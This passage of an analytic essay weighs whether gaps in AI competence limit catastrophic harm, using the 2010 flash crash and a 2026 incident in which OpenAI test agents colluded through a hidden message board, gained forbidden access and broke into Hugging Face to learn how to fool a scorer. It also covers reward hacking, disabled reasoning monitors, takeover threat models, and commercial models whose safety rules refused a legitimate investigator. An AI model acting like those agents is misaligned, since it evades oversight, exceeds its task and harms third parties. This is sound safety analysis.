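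According to both this theory and the weak-points argument, incompetence can protect people, but the two differ on how long that protection will last. Theorem 1 assumes a nearly perfect optimiser, while P2 is the claim that real systems will be nothing like one. A defender of P2 could say that real systems will stay near the top of the table.

P1 weakens that reply. If developers correct only the mistakes that lower a system's score, the system should become very good at raising its score and stay poor at everything else. The grid agent would be excellent at reducing reported outages and bad at foreseeing a blackout. The harm would come from the same uneven ability that the weak-points argument treats as a source of safety.

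P2 protects better against extreme ways of raising a score than against ordinary ones. Adjusting software settings is familiar work for a programming agent, but turning the earth into paperclips would involve thousands of tasks that no developer had tested. Gaps in competence should therefore limit how far a system can reduce the things its objective omits, even if they do little to prevent damage within its ordinary work.

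### Cheap ways to satisfy an objective

A flawed objective might also make a system harmless. If the system can get a perfect score by cheating, it doesn't need to take over anything. Marklund and colleagues note that most examples of reward hacking in earlier research were benign and that designers can usually fix the problem by changing the objective.

Suppose cheating gives a system 99 per cent of the highest possible score for certain, while a takeover would give it the full score if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. The takeover has the higher expected score only if its chance of success is above 99 per cent, and weak points make that very unlikely. This reasoning fails if the score has no upper limit. If cheating gives a million points and a successful takeover would give a trillion, the takeover has the higher expected score whenever its chance of success is above one in a million.

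Even a system that has set its own reward to the maximum may keep acting. Kovarik and colleagues point out that it might try to ensure its long-term survival, or to run many copies of itself at high speed, and could use up a great deal of the earth's resources doing so. A system whose objective is to add up reward over time has a reason to protect itself, while one that only has to reach the maximum once can stop, apart from the over-verification problem.

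An AI system can also be dangerous if it stops working. Growiec and Prettner imagine a system that runs a fully automated economy and then finds a way to reward itself without doing the work. People would hardly notice if this happened on the system's first day, but if it happened after they had forgotten how to run the factories, the same flaw would cause a catastrophe. They might have to rebuild with primitive technology in the middle of violent conflict.

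A cheat that takes a system little effort can do serious harm to everyone else. An agent might loosen a safety threshold instead of repairing a power line because that takes much less effort. The circling boat in Coast Runners was harmless because nothing outside the game depended on winning the race.

The record of benign cases is also weaker evidence than it looks. The examples that Marklund and colleagues cite date from 2015 to 2019, long before AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and people record only the cheats they notice. Reward hacking gives some reason to doubt that a system would attempt a takeover, but it supports C3, the claim that a badly specified system can do great harm without being competent at everything.

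### Correcting the objective as problems appear

In practice, designers can change an objective after they write it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extend their model so that the person checks the state of the world at regular intervals and then either changes the objective or switches the robot off.

This isn't enough in the worst case. The robot might destroy a vast amount of an omitted feature in the first instant for a tiny gain in its score, so the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add the assumption that the robot is efficient, meaning it gives up omitted features only where this frees resources for the features in its objective. The person can then guarantee improvement for small changes by choosing an objective made up of the features that currently bring the most extra value for the resources they use.

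In the recommendation system, an extra unit of diversity at first uses seven times as much of the limited attention and space as an extra unit of revenue, so an objective that counts only revenue and engagement makes sense. At the even split, an extra unit of any of the four features uses the same amount, and shifting resources between them can no longer raise the total. Designers who check at that point can stop the system while the total is 20, before it falls to 14.1.

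The guarantee also requires that the robot change the world slowly compared with how often people check on it, and that it not interfere with their ability to change its objective.

Another approach is to make the robot keep every omitted feature constant, so that any gain in its score is a real gain. In the model, combining this with regular updates eventually leads to the best possible state. This is difficult because designers have to protect things they never thought to mention, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect it to remain hard to do reliably.

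Marklund and colleagues agree that updates should help, since the designer could react to what the agent does and the agent could ask about outcomes it was unsure of. They leave open when this would be enough to prevent a catastrophe. Designers can usually rule out a failure once they have identified it, but there may be far too many possible failures to find in advance. Fixing ten kinds of loophole helps a great deal if those ten cause 90 per cent of the trouble. But if there are 10,000 equally likely kinds, fixing ten removes only 0.1 per cent of them, and a capable optimiser will use another.

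Growiec and Prettner go further and argue that there is no room for trial and error. A system that had taken control would not let people switch it off or reprogram it, so people would have to get its goals right before then. This argument applies only after a takeover. Before one, P2 implies that correction is easier, because a system with many gaps will find it harder to resist. It is uncertain whether the mistakes of weak systems will reveal the flaws that matter in strong ones. They would not in the case where a new technology separates the goods people enjoy from the goods they need, because the objective would appear to work well until the technology existed.

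The feedback used to correct a system can also become its objective. Kovarik and colleagues observe that a system under continuous human feedback is in effect maximising human approval over the long run. It can gain approval by solving problems or by hiding them, and the grid agent's changes to the simulator would be an example of hiding them.

Finally, people have to make the correction before the harm occurs. If engineers reviewed the grid agent's work once a month, they could probably catch a slow decline in maintenance. But if the agent loosened the safety thresholds on the second day and a heatwave overloaded the grid on the tenth, the blackout would come before the first review.

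## How large the harm could be

The blackout is hypothetical, but badly specified systems such as Robodebt have caused real damage. Premise P5 of the weak-points argument is that the largest catastrophes require a takeover. If P5 is true, there is a limit to the harm that a system with too many gaps to take over can do. That limit depends partly on what has stopped the damage in real cases.

### The flash crash of 2010

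On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, an American mutual fund company set a computer program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in share prices. (The value of an E-mini follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.) The program aimed to keep its sales at 9 per cent of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by the staff of two market regulators, the CFTC and SEC. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes it at length.

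In effect, the program used trading volume as a proxy for how much the market could absorb. On a calm day, heavy trading usually means plenty of buyers. In a panic, volume can also rise because traders are rushing to resell what they have just bought. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would sell about 900 in the next. If panic raised the volume to 50,000, it would sell about 4,500, so it might sell fastest when there were the fewest real buyers.

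The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. By then, standing offers to buy had fallen below 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of their level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in E-minis for five seconds. E-mini prices stabilised when trading resumed and soon began to rise, but many individual shares and funds kept falling for several more minutes. Over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those of 2:40 p.m. By 3:08 p.m. most prices had returned to normal.

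MIT Sloan Management Review's *Can High-Frequency Trading Drive the Stock Market Off a Cliff?* reports that share indices fell 9 per cent and lost more than a trillion dollars in value within 30 minutes. The indices recovered most of this and closed about 3 per cent down, according to the CFTC and SEC. The lasting losses fell on people who had sold near the bottom, including small investors who had told their brokers to sell automatically if a price dropped.

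The regulators' staff thought the sale had set off the crash, but other analysts dispute its role. Nanex, a company that sells market data, argued that the program never placed orders for immediate sale at the best available price. If so, it was waiting for buyers rather than pushing the price down. The economists Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the program's orders were for immediate sale. They suggested that the usual link between the price of E-minis and the price of a fund tracking the same shares may have broken down. Prices also recovered even though the program still had about 40,000 contracts left to sell when they turned, so its selling can't be the whole explanation.

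Kirilenko and colleagues found that the traders who normally buy and resell within the day never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, less than a tenth of what the fund wanted to sell. The most active of these traders, the high-frequency traders, behaved during the crash much as they had on the previous three days. An earlier version of the paper concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by getting their trades in ahead of everyone else. Chilton (2010), a commissioner at one of the two regulators, blamed no single culprit in his statement *Crash Cart*, and noted that bad economic news from Europe had unsettled the markets all day. Almost six years after the crash, different people were still blaming the fund, high-frequency traders, typing errors or a futures trader in London, according to WatersTechnology's *(Still) Deconstructing the Flash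 Crash*.

On any of these accounts, the software involved could only trade. The fund's program followed its instructions exactly, and the flaw was that its objective ignored price. The program's limited competence made this flaw worse, since a human trader would probably have noticed that the buyers had gone. The exchange's safeguard limited the harm, as did buyers who could tell that a large company had not lost most of its value in ten minutes, but the program's own weaknesses did not. The goal was also limited, because the program would stop after 75,000 contracts.

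### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can attack software. Each agent had to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, from a program with a known flaw. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access.

The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two people from METR and one from Redwood Research wrote after six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. The investigators relied heavily on AI systems to read this material, and they warn that those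 systems were often unreliable.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from a set of 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Within hours, agents worked out how to produce any flag without doing the task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the flag.

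METR found that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, although early reports, such as Fortune (2026), described the attack as a search for answers to the test. The attack did not improve the agents' scores, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained its flag and the agents could have submitted their flags days earlier.

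OpenAI's two reports and Hugging Face's disclosure give the following sequence.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves the first note for other agents |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using the message board and gaining forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the board, but they advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes the affected service offline and begins repairs |
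| 8 July | Agents set up a new board, a day after testing resumes |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects the attack and shuts them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who is responsible |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the attack to its own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |

OpenAI took nine days after the break-in to discover that its own agents were responsible. On 17 July it had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attacker had affected OpenAI's data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings.

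In its technical report, OpenAI says the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign that the attacker tampered with the company's public models and datasets. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its stolen passwords and keys. OpenAI paused some of its training, and its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published its findings on 26 August.

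This incident was small compared with a catastrophe, partly because of some of the agents' weaknesses. They interrupted each other's work, and some crashed their own runs in risky experiments. They also depended on OpenAI's computers. Early on 12 July, a large share of the runs ended at once, including those of all the main coordinators METR had identified, and the investigators don't know why.

The agents also misunderstood how the scorer worked, which helped cause the attack and kept it going for days after they had what they needed. A more competent system might have submitted its flags and stopped. Here a gap in competence gave hundreds of agents a reason to break into another company, whereas P2 treats such gaps as obstacles to a system's plans.

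The incident also counts against P4, the premise that one serious failure is enough to stop an attempt, because no single agent had to survive for the activity to continue. OpenAI's staff found the message board in June and cleared it in July, but agents built another within a day of resuming work. On 19 July, a different model found material left by earlier agents and used it to regain control of an OpenAI service.

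The damage was modest partly because the agents were trying to learn about a scorer, which doesn't require deleting data. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. Agents with the same access and a goal that rewarded destruction could probably have done much more harm.

### Levels of catastrophe

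People use "catastrophe" for very different things. For Marklund and colleagues, it can mean the loss of one company's records. P5 can't be tested until "largest" has a definition. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define three outcomes from which there is no recovery:

- Human extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains.
- Irreversible civilizational collapse means that people may survive but have permanently lost the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilization.
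- Permanent human disempowerment means that humanity has permanently lost meaningful influence over its long-term future, along with any realistic way to regain it. People might still be numerous and prosperous.

A disaster that killed billions would be none of these if the survivors could recover. The number of deaths is therefore a poor guide to whether the damage is permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that failing to recover by a given date doesn't prove recovery is impossible. Anyone who predicts a permanent collapse has to explain why the survivors' descendants could never rebuild.

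The table adds three smaller levels of harm. Nobody has measured what each level requires, so the entries are rough.

| Level | Competence | Access | Time | Self-sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contained incident | One skill, possibly a crude one | One organisation or market | Minutes to weeks | None |
| Disruption across a sector | One skill that works against many organisations | Systems that a whole industry uses | Hours to months | None |
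| Mass death | Enough to cause or worsen a lethal event | Weapons, dangerous organisms, or supplies of food, water or power | Hours to years | None |
| Collapse without recovery | Enough to do worldwide damage and prevent rebuilding | Essential services in nearly every country | Generations | Probably full, unless the damage lasts by itself |
| Permanent disempowerment | Good enough for institutions to rely on, or able to seize and hold power | Government, the economy and defence | Possibly decades | None while people do the physical work |
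| Extinction | Enough to reach every group of survivors | The whole inhabited world, or something everyone needs to live | Possibly years | Full, if the system has to keep working after most people die |

Sienicki and Sienicki list five properties that help an AI system cause harm by itself: capability, autonomy, access, persistence and strategic competence. They stress that a system doesn't need all five, because a narrow ability can be enough if it controls something important, and one brief action can have lasting effects. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had a great deal of the first four but much less strategic competence, since the campaign served no purpose. The flash-crash program had almost no general ability but had access to billions of dollars' worth of contracts.

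### Which weak points stop each level

None of the four kinds of weak point reliably prevents a contained incident. A gap in the system's competence or a flaw in its objective can cause one, and its dependence on people matters little when the harm is over in minutes.

Disruption across a sector needs either one system with wide access or many systems with the same fault. Differences between organisations usually protect against this. Hospitals with different software won't all lose their records on the same day, and a hospital that still has paper forms can go on treating patients. This protection depends on the organisations at risk, not on the AI system's abilities, so even a very incompetent system could disrupt every hospital if they had all bought it.

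Gaps in competence matter more for mass death. An AI system acting alone would usually have to obtain dangerous materials, get physical work done and avoid discovery, and current systems have had little practice at doing all of this together. But dependence on people offers little protection, because the system could cause the deaths long before it needed people to repair it. Mass death also doesn't always require a plan. The imaginary dam software killed thousands through ordinary scheduling decisions that put off repairs until the dam burst. P5 is therefore false if "the largest catastrophes" include disasters that kill many thousands of people, and it is doubtful for disasters that kill millions.

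A permanent collapse is harder to cause. Survivors would have books, tools, scrap metal and reason to work together. To stop them from rebuilding, a system would have to keep interfering for generations. It would need to be almost fully self-sufficient, and survivors could exploit any weak points. A system might also cause a collapse without enforcing it, for instance if an automated economy suddenly stopped after people had forgotten how to run it. Even then, people could usually relearn what they had forgotten.

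Permanent disempowerment counts as a takeover, so P5 is true almost by definition for this outcome. But P1 to P4 don't necessarily prevent it, because they describe a system that tries to seize control and makes a fatal mistake. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes people handing over decisions one at a time, with no single attempt that could fail. If the software makes a mistake in its first year of setting taxes, officials correct the mistake and keep using the software. Such weak points slow the process, but people remove them voluntarily, and each correction gives them more reason to rely on the system.

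Sienicki and Sienicki write the total probability of a permanent outcome in a way that keeps this route separate:

P(permanent outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(permanent outcome without a catastrophe).

Here, "catastrophe" means a disaster on the scale of a whole civilization, and Q is the chance of avoiding all three permanent outcomes after a catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe is 4 per cent, Q is 90 per cent, and the chance of gradual disempowerment without a catastrophe is 1 per cent. The total chance of a permanent outcome is then 1.4 per cent, with 0.4 per cent coming from catastrophe and 1 per cent from gradual disempowerment. If weak points halve the chance of a catastrophe, the total falls only to 1.2 per cent, because the chance of gradual disempowerment stays at 1 per cent.

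### Whether AI could kill everyone

Extinction needs the most explanation. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave about 800,000 alive, spread across the world.

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of the research organisation RAND examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered disease or deliberate changes to the climate. They could not describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively a threat to the whole species, but they could not rule one out either. They judged that extinction would be immensely difficult to cause, even for a capable system that was trying. They thought nuclear war was unlikely to kill everyone, but found engineered disease and deliberate climate change harder to dismiss.

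According to the RAND study, an AI system would need four things to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control over important physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping it and overlooking the danger, and the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

The weak-points argument is strongest for the last three conditions. Gaps in competence make it harder for an AI to control physical systems and to deceive people for long periods, and its dependence on people conflicts with the fourth condition. The fourth is also the furthest from being met, though Cotra and Lee differ widely on how soon AI systems could meet it.

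The first condition is easier to dispute. It follows from the difficulty of the task, since a system is unlikely to hunt down scattered survivors by accident. But in Growiec and Prettner's model, the system kills everyone without aiming to, by no longer providing something they all need. The two views can be reconciled by considering whether the survivors' fates are linked. Suppose there are 1,000 isolated communities and each has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is about 1 in 23,000. If they all depend on the same air, the chance may be close to 99 per cent.

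An unintended extinction would therefore have to work through something the whole world shares, such as the air or climate. To change either enough to cause extinction, a system would need enormous industrial resources, and it would have to keep control of them while people tried to stop it. This would amount to a takeover in practice. P5 is therefore plausible for extinction by an AI system acting on its own, although a system that caused an irreversible change quickly might not need lasting control.

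### When people supply what the system lacks

The weak-points argument applies to an AI system that has to do everything itself. A person who wants to cause harm can do the parts that the system does badly, such as choosing the target, renting the building, carrying the equipment and rejecting bad advice. P3 then requires far less of the system, because the system needs to supply only the skill that the person lacks. Sienicki and Sienicki note that misuse may begin with a system that works exactly as its makers intended.

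Suppose one person in ten million, or about 800 people worldwide, would kill as many people as possible if they could. If one in a thousand of them has the necessary skills, that is fewer than one person on average. If AI raises the share to one in twenty, it is 40 people. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why an AI system with many gaps in its abilities could still greatly increase the danger. The system would need no goals of its own, and a test of whether it could take over would not measure this risk.

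People who know how to do something dangerous still need the materials and the practical skill, and they can be caught while planning an attack. Defenders can use AI too. Hugging Face first detected the July attack with the help of AI, then used AI to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. But safety rules in the commercial models it tried first blocked its requests, because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company had to run GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on its own computers. Hugging Face advises other companies to have such a model ready before they need it.

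How much harm misuse does depends mainly on what the person wants. Most criminals want money and have reason to avoid destroying the economy they steal from. A few groups have wanted mass death, and a state at war may accept it. P5 gives no protection against these groups and states, since neither the attacker nor the system has to take control of anything to cause mass death. Extinction would still be very hard to cause, for the reasons the RAND study gives.

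### Many systems failing together

A disaster can also be larger when many systems share a weak point. Suppose 1,000 electricity companies each use an AI system with a 1 per cent chance of a serious failure in any year. If the systems are all different and fail independently, about ten companies have a failure each year, and their neighbours can help. If all the companies use the same system and it fails because of a shared fault, all 1,000 fail at once in about one year out of 100, and none fail in the other years. Both cases average ten failures a year, but only the second can leave a whole continent without power.

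Sienicki and Sienicki raise this concern about systems that share a model, data or infrastructure, and note that the consequences would depend on the safeguards in each place. In the flash crash, the software belonged to many firms, but much of it responded to falling prices by selling. Arbitrage, in which traders profit from price differences between markets, then spread the fall from one market to the next.

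The agents in the Hugging Face attack were mostly copies of one model. Of the 533 that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent quickly joined in, according to METR. They often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Some agents refused, and OpenAI quotes the reasoning of several that called the activity unethical and left the board. It also reports that a few took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data. Agents also influenced each other. One had decided that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead when another agent posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

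Weak points in AI systems provide more safety when they differ from one system to another. If one system tries to cause harm, another without the same fault may detect the attempt.

People's safeguards can also fail together. Suppose a disaster happens only if five safeguards all fail, and each fails 10 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all five fail is 1 in 100,000. But if there is also a 1 per cent chance of some event that disables all of them, the overall chance rises to about 1 in 100.

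OpenAI similarly had safety instructions, automatic reviewers and software that checks models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but none of them was running during the test. It had left some of them off to measure what the models could do without restraints. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring of reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. However, it based that estimate on a monitor it had improved using the incident, so the original version might have done worse.

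### Whether recoverable harm is the limit

One view is that the most AI can realistically cause is severe but recoverable harm. The flash crash lasted less than an hour, and Hugging Face rebuilt its systems. A much worse disaster would have to spread worldwide, overcome people's attempts to stop it, and leave the survivors unable ever to recover. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that evidence that AI can start a disaster doesn't show that any of these would follow, so each needs its own evidence. Incidents also lead people to improve their defences. OpenAI now requires monitoring for the kind of test that went wrong, and expects staff who receive the most serious alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

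The opposing view is that this limit will last only while AI systems' abilities remain so uneven. The agents at Hugging Face were good enough to break into a technology company, but they misunderstood the test they were taking and depended on computers that someone else could switch off. A later system might have better judgement and a goal that extends beyond one task, and it might copy itself to computers that its developers don't control. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and expects many other models, including some that anyone can download, to have comparable abilities soon.

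Small disasters are weak evidence about a future system of that kind. If people survive a hundred incidents because the systems involved had poor judgement, they learn little about how they would cope with one that had good judgement. The improvements that follow an incident may also miss the real problem, as OpenAI's repairs did on 5 July. But nobody has shown that people's control over AI must fall behind what it can do. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gap between the two but have no common scale for measuring them. They also accept that existing safeguards may remain adequate for some time even if the gap is growing.

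The first view is stronger where the protection doesn't depend on AI's weaknesses. People are spread across the world and live in very different conditions, and this would still be true if AI systems became perfectly competent. It makes extinction difficult for any attacker to cause, although a competent and self-sufficient system could keep trying for decades. Being spread out gives people much less protection against disempowerment, because a government that no longer answers to its citizens can rule scattered villages as well as cities.

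Different levels of harm may become possible at different times. Misuse of AI, or faults that many systems share, could already make mass death possible, whatever gaps remain in what the systems can do. Permanent human disempowerment would require institutions to trust AI systems with most important decisions, but it could happen while people still do the physical work. AI alone probably couldn't cause human extinction until machines can maintain themselves.
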